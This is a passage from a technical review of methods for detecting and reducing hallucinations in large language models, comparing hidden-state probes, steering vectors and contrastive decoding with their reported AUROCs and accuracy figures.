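Softmax turns these lengths into a distribution over tokens. The ICR score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between this distribution and the attention averaged over heads, computed only over the tokens that receive the most attention. Zhang and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that attention drove the update, and a high score as a sign that the feed-forward layer did. Averaging the scores over tokens gives one number per layer, and a small neural network uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the answer is sound.

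The ICR Probe had AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.84 across three models and four datasets. It had the highest score in 10 of the 12 combinations, and its average lead over Azaria and Mitchell's network was 0.025. The network did better in the other two, both on TriviaQA. With Qwen2.5, it scored 0.82 and the ICR Probe scored 0.77. Zhang and colleagues didn't include a regularised linear probe in this comparison.

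The interpretation of the ICR score is doubtful. A head's output-value matrix can change the direction of what the head reads, so a head that reads "rainy" and promotes "dry" could produce a high score even if the feed-forward layer contributed nothing. An experiment on Gemma-2 also suggests that agreement with attention isn't the main signal. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the attention weights with equal ones, AUROC fell by only 0.03 to 0.06. Most of the signal must come from how evenly the update projects onto the tokens, regardless of which tokens received the most attention.

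HalluShift, another detector from 2025, also tracks change across layers by measuring how the distribution of internal values shifts. Its classifier combines these shifts with features of the token probabilities, so its overall accuracy can't show how much the shifts contribute.

### Counting the directions in a text

Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), in *D-Score*, use a single layer but all the tokens of a text. They put the tokens' hidden states side by side as the columns of a matrix and compute its singular values. Each singular value measures how strongly the states extend along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The D-Score counts the singular values that are within a factor $\tau$ of the largest:

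$$D_\tau = \text{number of } i \text{ with } \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_i} \leq \tau$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 10 and two short texts each have five singular values, the largest being 100. Then every value of at least 10 counts.

| | Singular values | D-Score |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 100, 12, 8, 5, 3 | 2 |
| Spread out | 100, 60, 35, 20, 12 | 5 |

A detector with an alarm level of 3 would flag only the second text. Raimondi and colleagues expect a false claim to spread the states out because the model may represent both the claim and evidence against it. They prove that if this evidence adds $q$ strong directions at right angles to the existing ones, none stronger than the strongest existing one, the score rises by at least $q$. But the proof also applies to anything else that adds such directions, such as a change of subject.

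The D-Score measures how varied a text's hidden states are, not how they move, even though they are described as a trajectory. Shuffling the columns of a matrix doesn't change its singular values, so the states would get the same score in any order.

The D-Score's results are also modest. Its AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.67 on FAVA-Annotation, a set of model outputs with marked factual errors, and between 0.57 and 0.62 on RAGTruth summaries. An earlier method based on the same kind of spectrum scored 0.52 to 0.58. At a false-alarm rate of about 5%, the D-Score detected 12% to 18% of the hallucinated texts. These figures are for the best-performing layer, and the study didn't compare the method with a trained probe.

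Raimondi and colleagues removed from FAVA-Annotation the hallucinated texts that Llama-3-8B failed to recognise as hallucinated when asked. This raised the model's AUROC to 0.73. They conclude that the score works best on errors the model can recognise. But asking the model would catch every hallucinated text in this subset.

Length could explain part of the signal. A text of five tokens can't score above 5, while a longer one can. Longer texts are also more likely to be labelled hallucinated, because one unsupported passage is enough. If every sentence had a 5% chance of containing one, 14% of three-sentence texts and 40% of ten-sentence texts would be labelled hallucinated. Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge that length may affect the score, but they didn't test how well length alone predicts hallucination.

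### Averaging probes over depth

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, try to predict errors before the model generates an answer. At the last token of the prompt, they train a linear probe on every attention head's output and keep the best head in each layer. The probe's score before it becomes a probability is $L_l$, and HalluTracer averages these scores over all $m$ layers:

$$\bar{L} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{l=1}^{m} L_l$$

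The test covered six models and four benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks put a finished statement in the prompt, so the model only has to read it. On these, the average over layers had a mean AUROC of 0.897, compared with 0.875 for the best single layer chosen on the training data. The average scored higher in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.006 to 0.052. A classifier that used only the statement's length reached at most 0.555.

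However, an average over layers contains no information about movement. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 have the same average as 3, 2 and 1. The improvement more likely comes from reducing noise, as when someone averages several readings from an unreliable thermometer. If all layers were equally accurate and the correlation between their errors were $r$, averaging would improve the ratio of signal to noise by a factor of

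$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{r + (1-r)/m}}$$

With 32 layers and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio would rise by about 11%. Guo and colleagues measured an average rise from 1.90 to 2.11, also about 11%.

They then tested whether the differences between layers added anything. Instead of weighting all layers equally, they calculated the weights that best separated true from false statements in the training data. These weights can be negative, so a detector could subtract layer 19's score from layer 20's if the change between them were informative. The fitted weights raised the signal-to-noise ratio slightly, to 2.17, but the mean AUROC was 0.896, no better than the plain average. With less training data, the fitted weights often did clearly worse, because fitting them requires estimating how the errors of every pair of layers vary together.

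The differences between layers separated true from false statements somewhat, but they mostly repeated information already in the average. Adding explicit trajectory features, such as the change from each layer to the next, improved the classifiers' AUROC by at most 0.006. This is the most direct evidence so far against a large benefit from movement. But the test used one probe score per layer, so it could have missed movement in directions that the probes don't measure.

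TruthfulQA was the only benchmark in which the models had to generate their own answers. HalluTracer's AUROCs there were between 0.71 and 0.81. On average, it scored 0.014 higher than an existing method that learns how to combine layers, but its results varied between test folds with a standard deviation of 0.013 to 0.044, so the small lead doesn't show that one method is better than the other.

### A difference between averages

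Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, argue that a well-regularised linear probe already extracts almost all the available information. They gave three models ready-made true and false texts from three datasets and recorded the hidden state at the last token. The mean shift is the difference between the average state for false texts and the average state for true ones:

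$$\delta = \mu_{\text{false}} - \mu_{\text{true}}$$

Measuring how far each state extends along this one direction gave an AUROC of 0.834. Removing the direction from the states reduced a linear classifier's AUROC to 0.499, which is no better than guessing. But a regularised linear probe on the whole state reached 0.952, so the other directions must also be useful.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a state has two coordinates, and $n$ is a number that varies widely from question to question. The state is $(n, n)$ for a true answer and $(n+2, n)$ for a false one. The averages differ only in the first coordinate, but that coordinate alone separates the answers poorly because $n$ varies so much. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives 0 for every true answer and 2 for every false one. The second coordinate contains no information about truth by itself, but subtracting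 it cancels $n$. If we remove the first coordinate, only $n$ is left, and we can no longer tell true answers from false ones.

When the two groups vary in the same way, the best linear weights for separating their averages are $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within the groups. This matrix has millions of entries, which are hard to estimate from a few thousand texts. A method designed to estimate such matrices reached 0.920, about 73% of the way from 0.834 to 0.952. Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent complexity comes from this estimation problem rather than from a complicated boundary between true and false states.

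The drop to 0.499 is weaker evidence than it seems. Once two groups have the same average, a linear classifier can barely separate them, though a nonlinear one might. A better test is the neural network trained on the same full states. Its AUROC was within 0.002 of the linear probe's in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

They also compared the linear probe with more elaborate detectors on the same texts:

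| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average of linear probes from five layers | 0.954 |
| Linear probe on the best layer | 0.952 |
| Attention network that reads many layers | 0.928 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's neural network | 0.919 |
| Linear probe on three layers joined together | 0.870 |
| Adapted version of the ICR Probe | 0.798 |
| Shape of the change in state length across layers | 0.773 |

The table supports the linear probe, but some of the gaps probably reflect tuning. The joined vector includes an early, a middle and a late layer. A probe on the middle layer alone scored 0.941, and the joined probe could have come close to that without using the other two layers. Its much lower score suggests that it wasn't regularised enough. One neural network matched the linear probe, so Azaria and Mitchell's lower score isn't due simply to using a neural network. In a separate test on instruction-tuned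 models, strengthening the regularisation penalty alone raised the linear probe's score from 0.935 to 0.957, a gain nearly as large as the ICR Probe's average lead over Azaria and Mitchell's network.

The comparison with the ICR Probe is also indirect, because the adapted version replaces attention with simple measures of how the state's length and direction change between layers, and it uses ready-made texts instead of the model's own answers. It shows that those simple measures lose information but doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues' results.

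The mean shift has a similar limit. Text length alone gave AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.61, so length can't explain the probe's success, but the true and false texts may also differ in style. When Lee and colleagues applied the direction from ready-made answers to Qwen2.5's own answers to TruthfulQA, the AUROC was 0.477, no better than chance. The study is therefore good evidence that simple probes work on texts a model reads, but weaker evidence that they detect the model's own errors.

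### What hidden states add to the output

A probe can score well using information already visible in the model's output. The final hidden state determines the next token's probabilities, so a probe could just recover the model's confidence. It would then detect errors about as well as the probabilities do, but combining the two would not improve detection.

To measure what hidden states add, Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, first built a strong detector without them. It combines five kinds of information: which answer the model gave, the answer's length and format, its text, the prompt, and signals from generation, such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. They then added the score of a linear probe on one layer and calculated the gain:

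$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}(\text{output and hidden state}) - \text{AUROC}(\text{output})$$

The experiments used two cybersecurity tasks. In the first, the model reads a description of an attack technique or software weakness and writes its catalogue number, such as CWE-79. An answer counts as false if it contains a catalogue number that doesn't exist. The second task is multiple choice.

| Task and model | Output only | Hidden state only | Both | Gain |
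|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue numbers, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Catalogue numbers, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

In the multiple-choice rows, the output detector receives the text of the chosen option but not the rest of the response. The omission matters for Llama, which usually explains its choice, while Qwen writes only a letter. With the full response, the score of Llama's output detector rose to 0.7689 and the gain from hidden states fell to 0.0387. The paper's abstract gives the gains as about 0.004 for catalogue numbers and 0.039 for multiple choice.

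The probe does best on catalogue numbers, but it also adds least there. One reason is that the same number can appear in both the training and the test data, so a classifier can learn which numbers don't exist. An output detector for Qwen reached 0.983 using only the numbers. The probe reads the hidden states at those numbers' tokens, so it may be learning much the same list of nonexistent numbers.

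The other reason is that an AUROC can't exceed 1. Qwen's output detector already scores 0.9889, so the largest possible gain is 0.0111, and the actual gain of 0.0016 is 14% of that. Llama's gain of 0.0040 is also 14% of its largest possible gain. On multiple choice, the share is 16% for Qwen and 17% for Llama with the full response included. Hidden states therefore close a similar share of the remaining gap in both tasks, although the raw gain on multiple choice is about 18 times as large for Qwen and 10 times as large for Llama.

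The gain also depends heavily on the quality of the output detector. When Li and colleagues removed the generation signals from Qwen's multiple-choice output detector, its AUROC fell to 0.568 and the gain from adding hidden states rose to 0.257. The combined detector's AUROC nevertheless fell from 0.849 to 0.825. A study that compared hidden states only with this weaker output detector would greatly overestimate what they add.

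Hidden states can still be useful even when they add little. The full output detector relies partly on repeated samples, which take more computation than one answer. On multiple choice, a probe on a single answer did slightly better than that detector for Qwen and clearly better for Llama. These results come from two fairly small models in one subject area, and the study didn't test trajectories.

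### Comparisons that would isolate movement

A detector that uses hidden-state movement can show that movement matters only if it beats a regularised linear probe that reads the same tokens. It should also beat an average of such probes over several layers, because HalluTracer improved on a single layer without using movement. The D-Score and ICR Probe studies made neither comparison.

A detector that uses hidden states needs to be compared with an equally strong one that uses the output text and token probabilities. If the prediction is made before the answer is generated, the baseline can still use the prompt and the probabilities of the first token. HalluTracer's main comparison uses neither as a baseline.

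Evaluations should test length as a detector by itself and also compare true and false texts of similar length. These checks matter most for the D-Score, whose maximum depends on the number of tokens. Every method should also get the same search over layers and penalty strengths, using data kept separate from the test set. Otherwise, a gain of two or three points may only reflect more careful tuning.

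The most informative experiment would start with a detector that uses the output and a well-tuned probe on one hidden state. Researchers would then add the states from other layers, and finally the features that describe how the state changes between layers. An improvement at the last step would be evidence that the movement itself helps to detect false answers.

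## What happens when the internal states are changed

Detectors only read a model's internal states, but researchers can also change the computation while the model writes and check whether its answers improve. They can add a vector to the internal states, subtract one prediction from another, or change how much particular heads and layers contribute. These methods leave the trained weights alone, so they could reduce hallucinations with little compute. But a truthfulness score can also rise because the model declines more questions or adapts to the style of one test, so a higher score means little unless researchers also measure what the change made worse.

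### Adding a vector

Nearly every steering study pushes the states along a direction $v$ with strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, applied this to truthfulness, and later papers often use their method, ITI, as a baseline. It works on the outputs of attention heads:

1. Run the model on TruthfulQA questions paired with true and false answers (5,918 pairs in all), and record every head's output at the last token.
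2. Train a linear probe for each head and rank the heads by accuracy on held-back pairs. In LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, the best head reached 83.3%, while many were near 50%.
3. For each of the top 48 heads, take the average output for true answers minus the average for false ones, and scale this difference to length 1. This is $v$. Measure the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the head's outputs along it.
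4. At every decoding step, add $\alpha\sigma v$ to the output of each selected head.

Li and colleagues tried different values on a small part of TruthfulQA and chose 48 heads and an $\alpha$ of 15, which moves each head's output by 15 standard deviations along $v$. If the outputs follow a bell curve, fewer than one in 10,000 would be even four standard deviations from the average, so ordinary text would practically never produce values 15 standard deviations away.

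Because the added vector is the same for every question, it can't supply a missing birthday or capital city. It can only change which of the model's possible replies is chosen.

In step 3, using the probe's own weights as the direction worked less well than using the difference between averages. The probe's weights raised the combined score for true and informative answers from 30.5% to 34.8%, while the difference between averages raised it to 42.3% and a random direction to 31.2%. A probe's weights are partly there to cancel irrelevant variation, as in the earlier example with states $(n, n)$ and $(n+2, n)$. In that example, moving a state along the probe's direction would change both coordinates, although true and false answers differ only in the first.

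Li and colleagues also compared ITI with fine-tuning the model and with putting example questions and answers in the prompt. Each method could use 5% of the TruthfulQA questions.

| LLaMA-7B | True answers | True × informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 31.6% | 30.5% | 25.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 47.1% | 36.1% | 24.2% |
| ITI | 49.1% | 43.5% | 25.9% |
| Examples in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% | 32.5% |
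| ITI and examples | 53.5% | 51.4% | 32.5% |

Putting examples in the prompt worked at least as well as ITI on every measure. The last column shows whether the model gives a true answer a higher probability than the false ones, and ITI barely changed that result. So with this little data, the ITI vector changed what the model wrote much more than how it ranked true answers against false ones.

Dividing the second column by the first gives the share of informative answers, which fell from about 97% to 89% with ITI. The number of "I have no comment" replies rose as $\alpha$ increased. But extra caution can't explain all of ITI's results, because in Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, ITI doubled the combined score from 32.5% to 65.1% while about 98% of the answers remained informative.

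Steering also made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text. LLaMA-7B's loss per token rose from 2.16 to 2.48, so the probability it assigned to the actual next token fell by about 27% on average (geometric mean). In Vicuna, another version trained on conversations, that probability roughly halved.

### Subtracting an early layer's prediction

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) changes the model's final word probabilities rather than its hidden states. The reasoning is that early layers predict words that merely fit the sentence, while later layers add facts, so a word that gains probability in the later layers is more likely to be true.

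At each decoding step, DoLa applies the logit lens to a range of earlier layers and picks the layer $M$ whose distribution differs most from that of the final layer $N$, by Jensen–Shannon divergence. It discards every token with less than a tenth of the top token's final probability. Each remaining token gets the score

$$\ln \frac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)}$$

Softmax then turns these scores into new probabilities. Suppose a model has to name the capital of Washington State and considers three cities:

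| | Seattle | Olympia | Spokane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer, $q_M$ | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Final layer, $q_N$ | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Ratio, $q_N/q_M$ | 0.65 | 2.80 | 3.00 |
| Score | −0.42 | 1.03 | discarded |
| New probability | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0 |

Ordinary decoding would most likely produce Seattle, but DoLa favours the correct answer, Olympia. Without the cut-off, DoLa would favour Spokane, which has the largest ratio even though the final layer assigns it a very low probability.

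DoLa relies on the assumption that changes in the later layers are improvements. But Jiang and colleagues found that in some errors on known facts, the right answer ranked first at a middle layer and then fell in rank. In those cases the wrong answer gains probability in the later layers, so DoLa could make the error more likely.

In the original LLaMA models, DoLa raised the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative from 26.9% to 40.8% at 7 billion parameters and from 34.8% to 49.2% at 65 billion. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the larger model improved from 51.2% to 54.0%, while the smaller one fell from 10.8% to 10.5%. DoLa also made models more likely to repeat earlier sentences during long reasoning, so Chuang and colleagues added a repetition penalty.

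### Subtracting a model without its retrieval heads

Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, build a deliberately worse version of the model to subtract. They rank attention heads with Wu and colleagues' needle test, mask the top ones, and run the intact and the masked model on the same text. The new probability of each token is proportional to

$$p_{\text{intact}}(x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{intact}}(x)}{p_{\text{masked}}(x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

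A token that is twice as probable in the intact model as in the masked one gains a factor of $2^\alpha$. In the main version, $\alpha$ is the entropy of the intact model's prediction. When the intact model gives nearly all the probability to one token, $\alpha$ is close to zero and the contrast has almost no effect. The method requires running the model a second time at every step.

If retrieval heads mainly copy from the context, the method should help when the model answers from supplied documents and do little when it relies on facts from training. The results mostly fit this. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, exact-match accuracy rose from 60.6% to 66.1% on NQ-Swap, where the documents contain an altered answer that the model has to follow. On MuSiQue with documents and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 69.8% to 74.5%, but without documents it fell from 14.6% to 13.9%. This pattern supports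 the proposed mechanism better than a single higher score would.

However, a simpler contrast often works as well or better. Context-aware decoding subtracts the predictions that the same model makes without the document, and does not require identifying retrieval heads. It reached 74.2% on NQ-Swap, though only 73.0% on the MuSiQue test. Much of DeCoRe's gain may therefore come from giving the document more influence on the output, regardless of which heads carry its information. Masking more heads also tended to reduce DeCoRe's advantage on questions with documents.

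### The same methods on a newer model

Gema and colleagues also tested ITI and DoLa on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The DoLa column shows results for the version that contrasts the final layer with the first half of the network.

| Test | Unchanged | ITI | DoLa | DeCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 44.6% | 66.1% | 43.7% | 53.0% |
| TruthfulQA, refusals | 43.9% | 25.5% | 45.0% | 38.7% |
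| TriviaQA | 56.6% | 48.4% | 56.6% | 56.4% |
| PopQA, questions on obscure subjects | 26.6% | 15.6% | 26.6% | 26.9% |
| Following all instructions in a prompt | 70.2% | 52.3% | 69.7% | 68.4% |
| News summaries, factual consistency | 47.6 | 34.4 | 47.2 | 66.1 |

ITI has by far the best TruthfulQA score but does much worse than the others on everything else. It learned its direction from TruthfulQA, and steering the model towards answers that contradict popular beliefs would raise its score there without making it more accurate about obscure subjects. Its summaries also overlapped less with the reference texts, and its accuracy on MuSiQue with documents and step-by-step reasoning fell from 69.8% to 38.3%.

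ITI reduced refusals here, but in LLaMA-7B a stronger intervention increased them. The direction evidently reflects whatever distinguishes true from false answers in TruthfulQA rather than caution itself, and its effect on refusals depends on the model.

Results also changed with model size. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the share of true and informative answers fell from 66.5% to 56.9% with ITI and to 49.1% with DeCoRe. These scores need some caution, because the unchanged 70-billion-parameter model was recorded as refusing 53.1% of the questions and giving informative answers to 77.7%. These figures add up to 130.8%, so at least 30.8% of its answers were counted as both. Either the automatic judge rates many refusals as informative, or the refusal count includes real answers.

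Gema and colleagues had their own method to promote, and ITI might do better with smaller changes to the internal states. ITI's losses were smaller in another team's test on Llama-3-8B, published with the layer-skipping method described next. Its score fell from 71.6% to 67.4% on TriviaQA and from 54.9% to 54.4% on GSM8K. DoLa did worse in that test than in the table above, losing about four points on both MMLU and CoQA. Neither team reproduced the large gains DoLa had brought to the original LLaMA models.

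### Weakening layers and strengthening heads

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping*, Li, You and colleagues (2026) found that removing layers from the second half of Llama-3-8B sometimes raised its TruthfulQA score. They therefore attribute hallucinations to deep layers, the opposite of DoLa's assumption. Their method, DeLask, looks for layers that reverse the change made by the previous layer.

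It applies the logit lens to get the distribution $p_j$ at each layer $j$, then compares successive changes by cosine similarity:

$$\Delta_j = p_j - p_{j-1}, \qquad c_j = \frac{\Delta_j \cdot \Delta_{j-1}}{\|\Delta_j\|\,\|\Delta_{j-1}\|}$$

If one layer moves 0.3 of the probability from Seattle to Olympia and the next moves 0.2 back, $c_j$ is −1. When $c_j$ is below −0.15, DeLask mixes the layer's hidden state with the previous one:

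$$h_j' = a\,h_j + (1-a)\,h_{j-1}, \qquad a = \sigma(\beta c_j)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the function used in the probes, not a standard deviation, so a stronger reversal should shift the mix towards the previous layer. But at the best-performing setting, $\beta = 0.01$, the weight $a$ ranges only from 0.4975 to 0.4996. In practice, DeLask roughly halves the update of every flagged layer, regardless of how strong the reversal is.

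The measure also doesn't distinguish mistakes from corrections. If a layer wrongly moves probability to Seattle and the next layer moves it back to Olympia, the measure flags the correction and DeLask weakens it.

On Llama-3-8B, accuracy rose from 53.33% to 54.10% on ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, and from 54.89% to 55.42% on GSM8K. The standard test sets have 1,172 and 1,319 questions, so these gains amount to nine and seven more right answers, which could easily be due to chance. The gains also depend on where the skipping starts. Starting at layer 16 of 32 gave the best result on all five tests Li and colleagues used for this comparison. On GSM8K, starting at layer 20 gave 54.72%, slightly below the unchanged model, and starting at layer 4 gave only 37.24%. TruthfulQA improved more, from 39.7% to 41.7% on its strictest multiple-choice measure, but this is the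 same test on which the chosen threshold and $\beta$ work best.

ReDeEP also treats late layers as a possible source of hallucinations, but only their feed-forward outputs. When a token's hallucination score passes a threshold, Sun and colleagues amplify the output of the selected copying heads and reduce that of the selected feed-forward layers, to make the model rely more on the document and less on what it learned in training. They multiply these outputs by 5 and 0.2 respectively on the RAGTruth dataset, and by the milder factors 2 and 0.5 on a second dataset, Dolly.

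GPT-4o compared answers with and without the intervention and more often judged the changed ones more truthful. But its instructions labelled one answer with the method's name and the other "Baseline", which revealed which one was supposed to be better. The instructions also discouraged ties. An answer that repeats one safe sentence from the document could win such a comparison, and Sun and colleagues don't measure whether the changed answers left out more information or whether the intervention reduced general ability.

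### A direction for making things up

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes vectors for a model's traits, including sycophancy, "evil" and a propensity to hallucinate, whereas ITI's vector separates true answers from false ones. According to The Decoder, the researchers find each vector by comparing the model's internal activity when it shows the trait with its activity when it doesn't. They tested the method on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

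A developer can monitor a model by measuring how far its hidden states extend along the vector and watching for an increase during a conversation. According to the abstract of *Persona vectors*, the vectors also help predict and control changes in the model's character, including those that come from further training.

A reading of this kind measures a tendency, so it could show that a model is likely to invent a biography, but it wouldn't identify the wrong date in one. Steering away from the vector might also make the model less likely to invent dates without adding to its factual knowledge.

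### Extra reasoning when the trajectory turns back

A constant push to the hidden states affects every token, including those the model would have got right. Another option is to intervene only when the hidden states suggest a problem. In *Geometry of Divergence*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried this with AI agents that handle simulated customer requests on τ-bench. When a signal from the hidden states passed its threshold, they switched on the model's thinking mode for that turn instead of editing the states. They measured completed tasks rather than false statements, so the study is only indirect evidence about hallucination.

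At each turn, they record one middle-layer hidden state $h_t$ at the end of the user's message. The temporal curvature compares the latest change with the one before:

$$\kappa_t = \frac{(h_t - h_{t-1}) \cdot (h_{t-1} - h_{t-2})}{\|h_t - h_{t-1}\|\,\|h_{t-1} - h_{t-2}\|}$$

A value near 1 means the state keeps moving in the same direction, and a value near −1 means it has turned back. Failed conversations had lower averages, but on τ-bench the differences were only 0.03 to 0.09. States that fluctuate at random around a fixed average would give about −0.5, so a negative value isn't alarming in itself.

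The paper reports that, compared with a model that never thinks, the triggers raised task success from 24.1% to 39.6% and cut the number of tokens by 11.2%. Averaged over the same two models and two types of task, a model that always thinks succeeded in about 35% of cases, as did one that thinks only in the first two turns. The triggered versions also think in those two turns, so the trigger itself adds about 4.5 percentage points.

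The 39.6% also involves some selection between two signals. Curvature alone averages 39.4%, and the variance slope alone averages 38.1%. The published success and token figures both match the result of picking the better signal in each of the four settings.

The variance slope results also make it less clear what the triggers detect. The slope measures whether the states spread out as the conversation continues, and it was higher in successful conversations than in failed ones. Yet the trigger switches on thinking when the slope is high, and it still works nearly as well. Triggering on turns when the model was about to look something up also worked, scoring 39.3% on the retail tasks with the smaller model, against 39.7% for curvature. Liang and colleagues didn't test a trigger that fires equally often at random turns, which would show whether the hidden states identify the right moments or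 whether occasional thinking is enough.

### More caution or fewer errors

TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as true, so a model that refuses every question gets a perfect truthfulness score. Chuang and colleagues' results show how much this can distort a comparison. They tested DoLa on LLaMA-33B alongside an older method that subtracts the predictions of a smaller model, LLaMA-7B. In the last two rows, every refusal is assumed to have counted as true.

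| LLaMA-33B | Unchanged | Smaller model subtracted | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness score | 62.5% | 81.5% | 56.4% |
| Refusals | 38.1% | 62.7% | 8.2% |
| True answers other than refusals | 24.4% | 18.8% | 48.2% |
| Share true when the model answered | 39% | 50% | 53% |

Subtracting the smaller model raised the truthfulness score by 19 points, although the model gave fewer true answers. DoLa lowered the score but nearly doubled the number of true answers. Refusals can still be useful, particularly where a wrong answer would do harm. A fair test would compare methods at the same refusal rate, since a model can improve its accuracy on the remaining questions just by skipping the hard ones. Ferrando and colleagues' "unknown" direction should be tested the same way, because it made the model refuse almost every time it was asked about an unfamiliar name.

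An intervention can reduce errors without fixing their cause. In LLaMA-7B, a few examples in the prompt worked at least as well as ITI, so the model could already give many of the right answers with a suitable prompt. The vector may have acted as a similar cue. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show that false answers arise because the 48 heads lack a truth signal. This inference is even weaker because the push is large enough to put the model in states it never normally reaches.

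Yu and colleagues' distinction between extraction and enrichment failures allows a sharper test of what steering does. Steering might bring out the right answer in an extraction failure, but it can't supply the fact that is missing in an enrichment failure. If steering raises the truthfulness score equally for both, the model is probably refusing or hedging more.

Researchers could also track the right answer's probability through the layers with and without steering. If a vector repairs recall, that probability should rise steeply, as Jiang and colleagues saw in correct answers. If steering only shifts probability from the wrong answer to the opening words of a refusal, the model has become more likely to refuse but still fails to recall the right answer.

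## How far the signals carry over to other tasks and models

Researchers usually build a detector or a steering vector from one model and one labelled dataset. But people ask about other subjects, in other formats and languages, and developers keep replacing the model. The ITI steering vector, learned from TruthfulQA, raised Llama-3's score on that test but lowered its scores on the others. Detectors can also fail outside the dataset they were built from, and a single benchmark score may not reveal it.

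### A benchmark score that mixes three tasks

RAGTruth covers question answering, summarisation and data-to-text writing, in which a model turns structured records into prose. ReDeEP, which compares how much an answer draws on the document and on feed-forward layers, had an AUROC of 0.73 for the three tasks combined. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) calculated ReDeEP's AUROC for each task separately and trained a plain logistic probe on the hidden states for comparison. The table gives both methods' AUROCs for Llama-2-7B.

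| | ReDeEP | Logistic probe |
|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | 0.395 | 0.656 |
| Question answering | 0.636 | 0.690 |
| Summaries | 0.577 | 0.638 |
| All three together | 0.732 | 0.795 |

Both detectors do better on the mixture of tasks than on any single task. On data-to-text, ReDeEP gave faithful responses higher hallucination scores than false ones more than half the time. With Llama-2-13B, ReDeEP's AUROC was 0.818 overall but no higher than 0.668 on any single task.

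This can happen when some tasks produce more hallucinations than others. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks with 100 responses each, and 80 responses are hallucinated in task A but only 20 in task B. A detector gives every response in task A a score of 1 and every response in task B a score of 0. Within each task all the scores tie, so the detector's AUROC is 0.5. For the two tasks combined, AUROC is the chance that a random hallucinated response scores higher than a random true one, with ties counting as half. In 64% of such pairs, the hallucinated response comes from task A and the true one from task B, so the detector ranks them correctly. In another 32%, both come from the same task and tie. The combined AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

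Dubanowska and colleagues tried a similar rule on RAGTruth, flagging every data-to-text response as hallucinated and no others. Its AUROC was 0.712, close to ReDeEP's 0.7325, and it correlated better with the human labels (0.45 against 0.40). Judging from the published precision figures, 123 of the 150 data-to-text responses in the test set were hallucinated, compared with 103 of the other 300. The rule therefore catches 54.4% of the hallucinated responses and leaves 87.9% of the true ones unflagged. The AUROC of a yes/no rule is the average of these two shares, which is 0.712.

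A trained probe can easily learn the same shortcut. When Dubanowska and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-2-7B's last layer to recognise the data-to-text prompts, it made no ranking errors. The mixture of tasks also helps explain why ReDeEP did so much worse in Qi and colleagues' comparison, which averaged over tasks instead of pooling them.

### From one dataset to another

Dubanowska and colleagues then trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The logistic probe's AUROC fell to 0.514 and ReDeEP's to 0.516. Azaria and Mitchell's network did slightly better, at 0.552. ReDeEP was also sensitive to its settings. Its AUROC on Dolly was 0.622 with settings chosen for that dataset and 0.50 with settings chosen for RAGTruth.

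The logistic probe's result may exaggerate the failure. In the RAGTruth tests, its AUROC equals its average recall to four decimals on two of the three tasks, which would happen if the researchers had calculated the AUROC from the probe's yes/no labels instead of its scores. On SQuAD, its averaged F1 score of 0.33 suggests that it gave most answers the same label. A change of dataset that raised all the probe's scores would have this effect even if the probe still ranked hallucinations above true answers. A new threshold would then restore much of its accuracy. But ReDeEP's figures don't show this pattern, and its score is still close to chance.

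Even new questions from the same dataset can be a harder test than they seem. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, sampled ten answers to each question. The released code of an earlier detector, HARP, puts 75% of the answers in the training set at random, whatever question they belong to. The chance that a given question then appears in both training and test data is

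$$1 - 0.75^{10} - 0.25^{10} \approx 0.944$$

If answers to the same question appear in both the training and test sets, the detector can learn which questions the model tends to get wrong. When Sharma and colleagues kept all the answers to each question in the same set, HARP's AUROC with Qwen2.5-7B on TyDiQA, a set of questions with supporting passages, fell from 0.918 to 0.799. The AUROC of their own detector, LOTUS, fell from 0.947 to 0.879.

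Even when the questions are separated, a detector's score can still reflect how difficult a new question looks. Sharma and colleagues therefore also calculated an AUROC that compares only answers to the same question. On TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered HARP's score from 0.775 to 0.678 and LOTUS's from 0.878 to 0.821. Differences between questions had raised the pooled scores, much as differences between tasks do in RAGTruth.

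### Different prompts for the same questions

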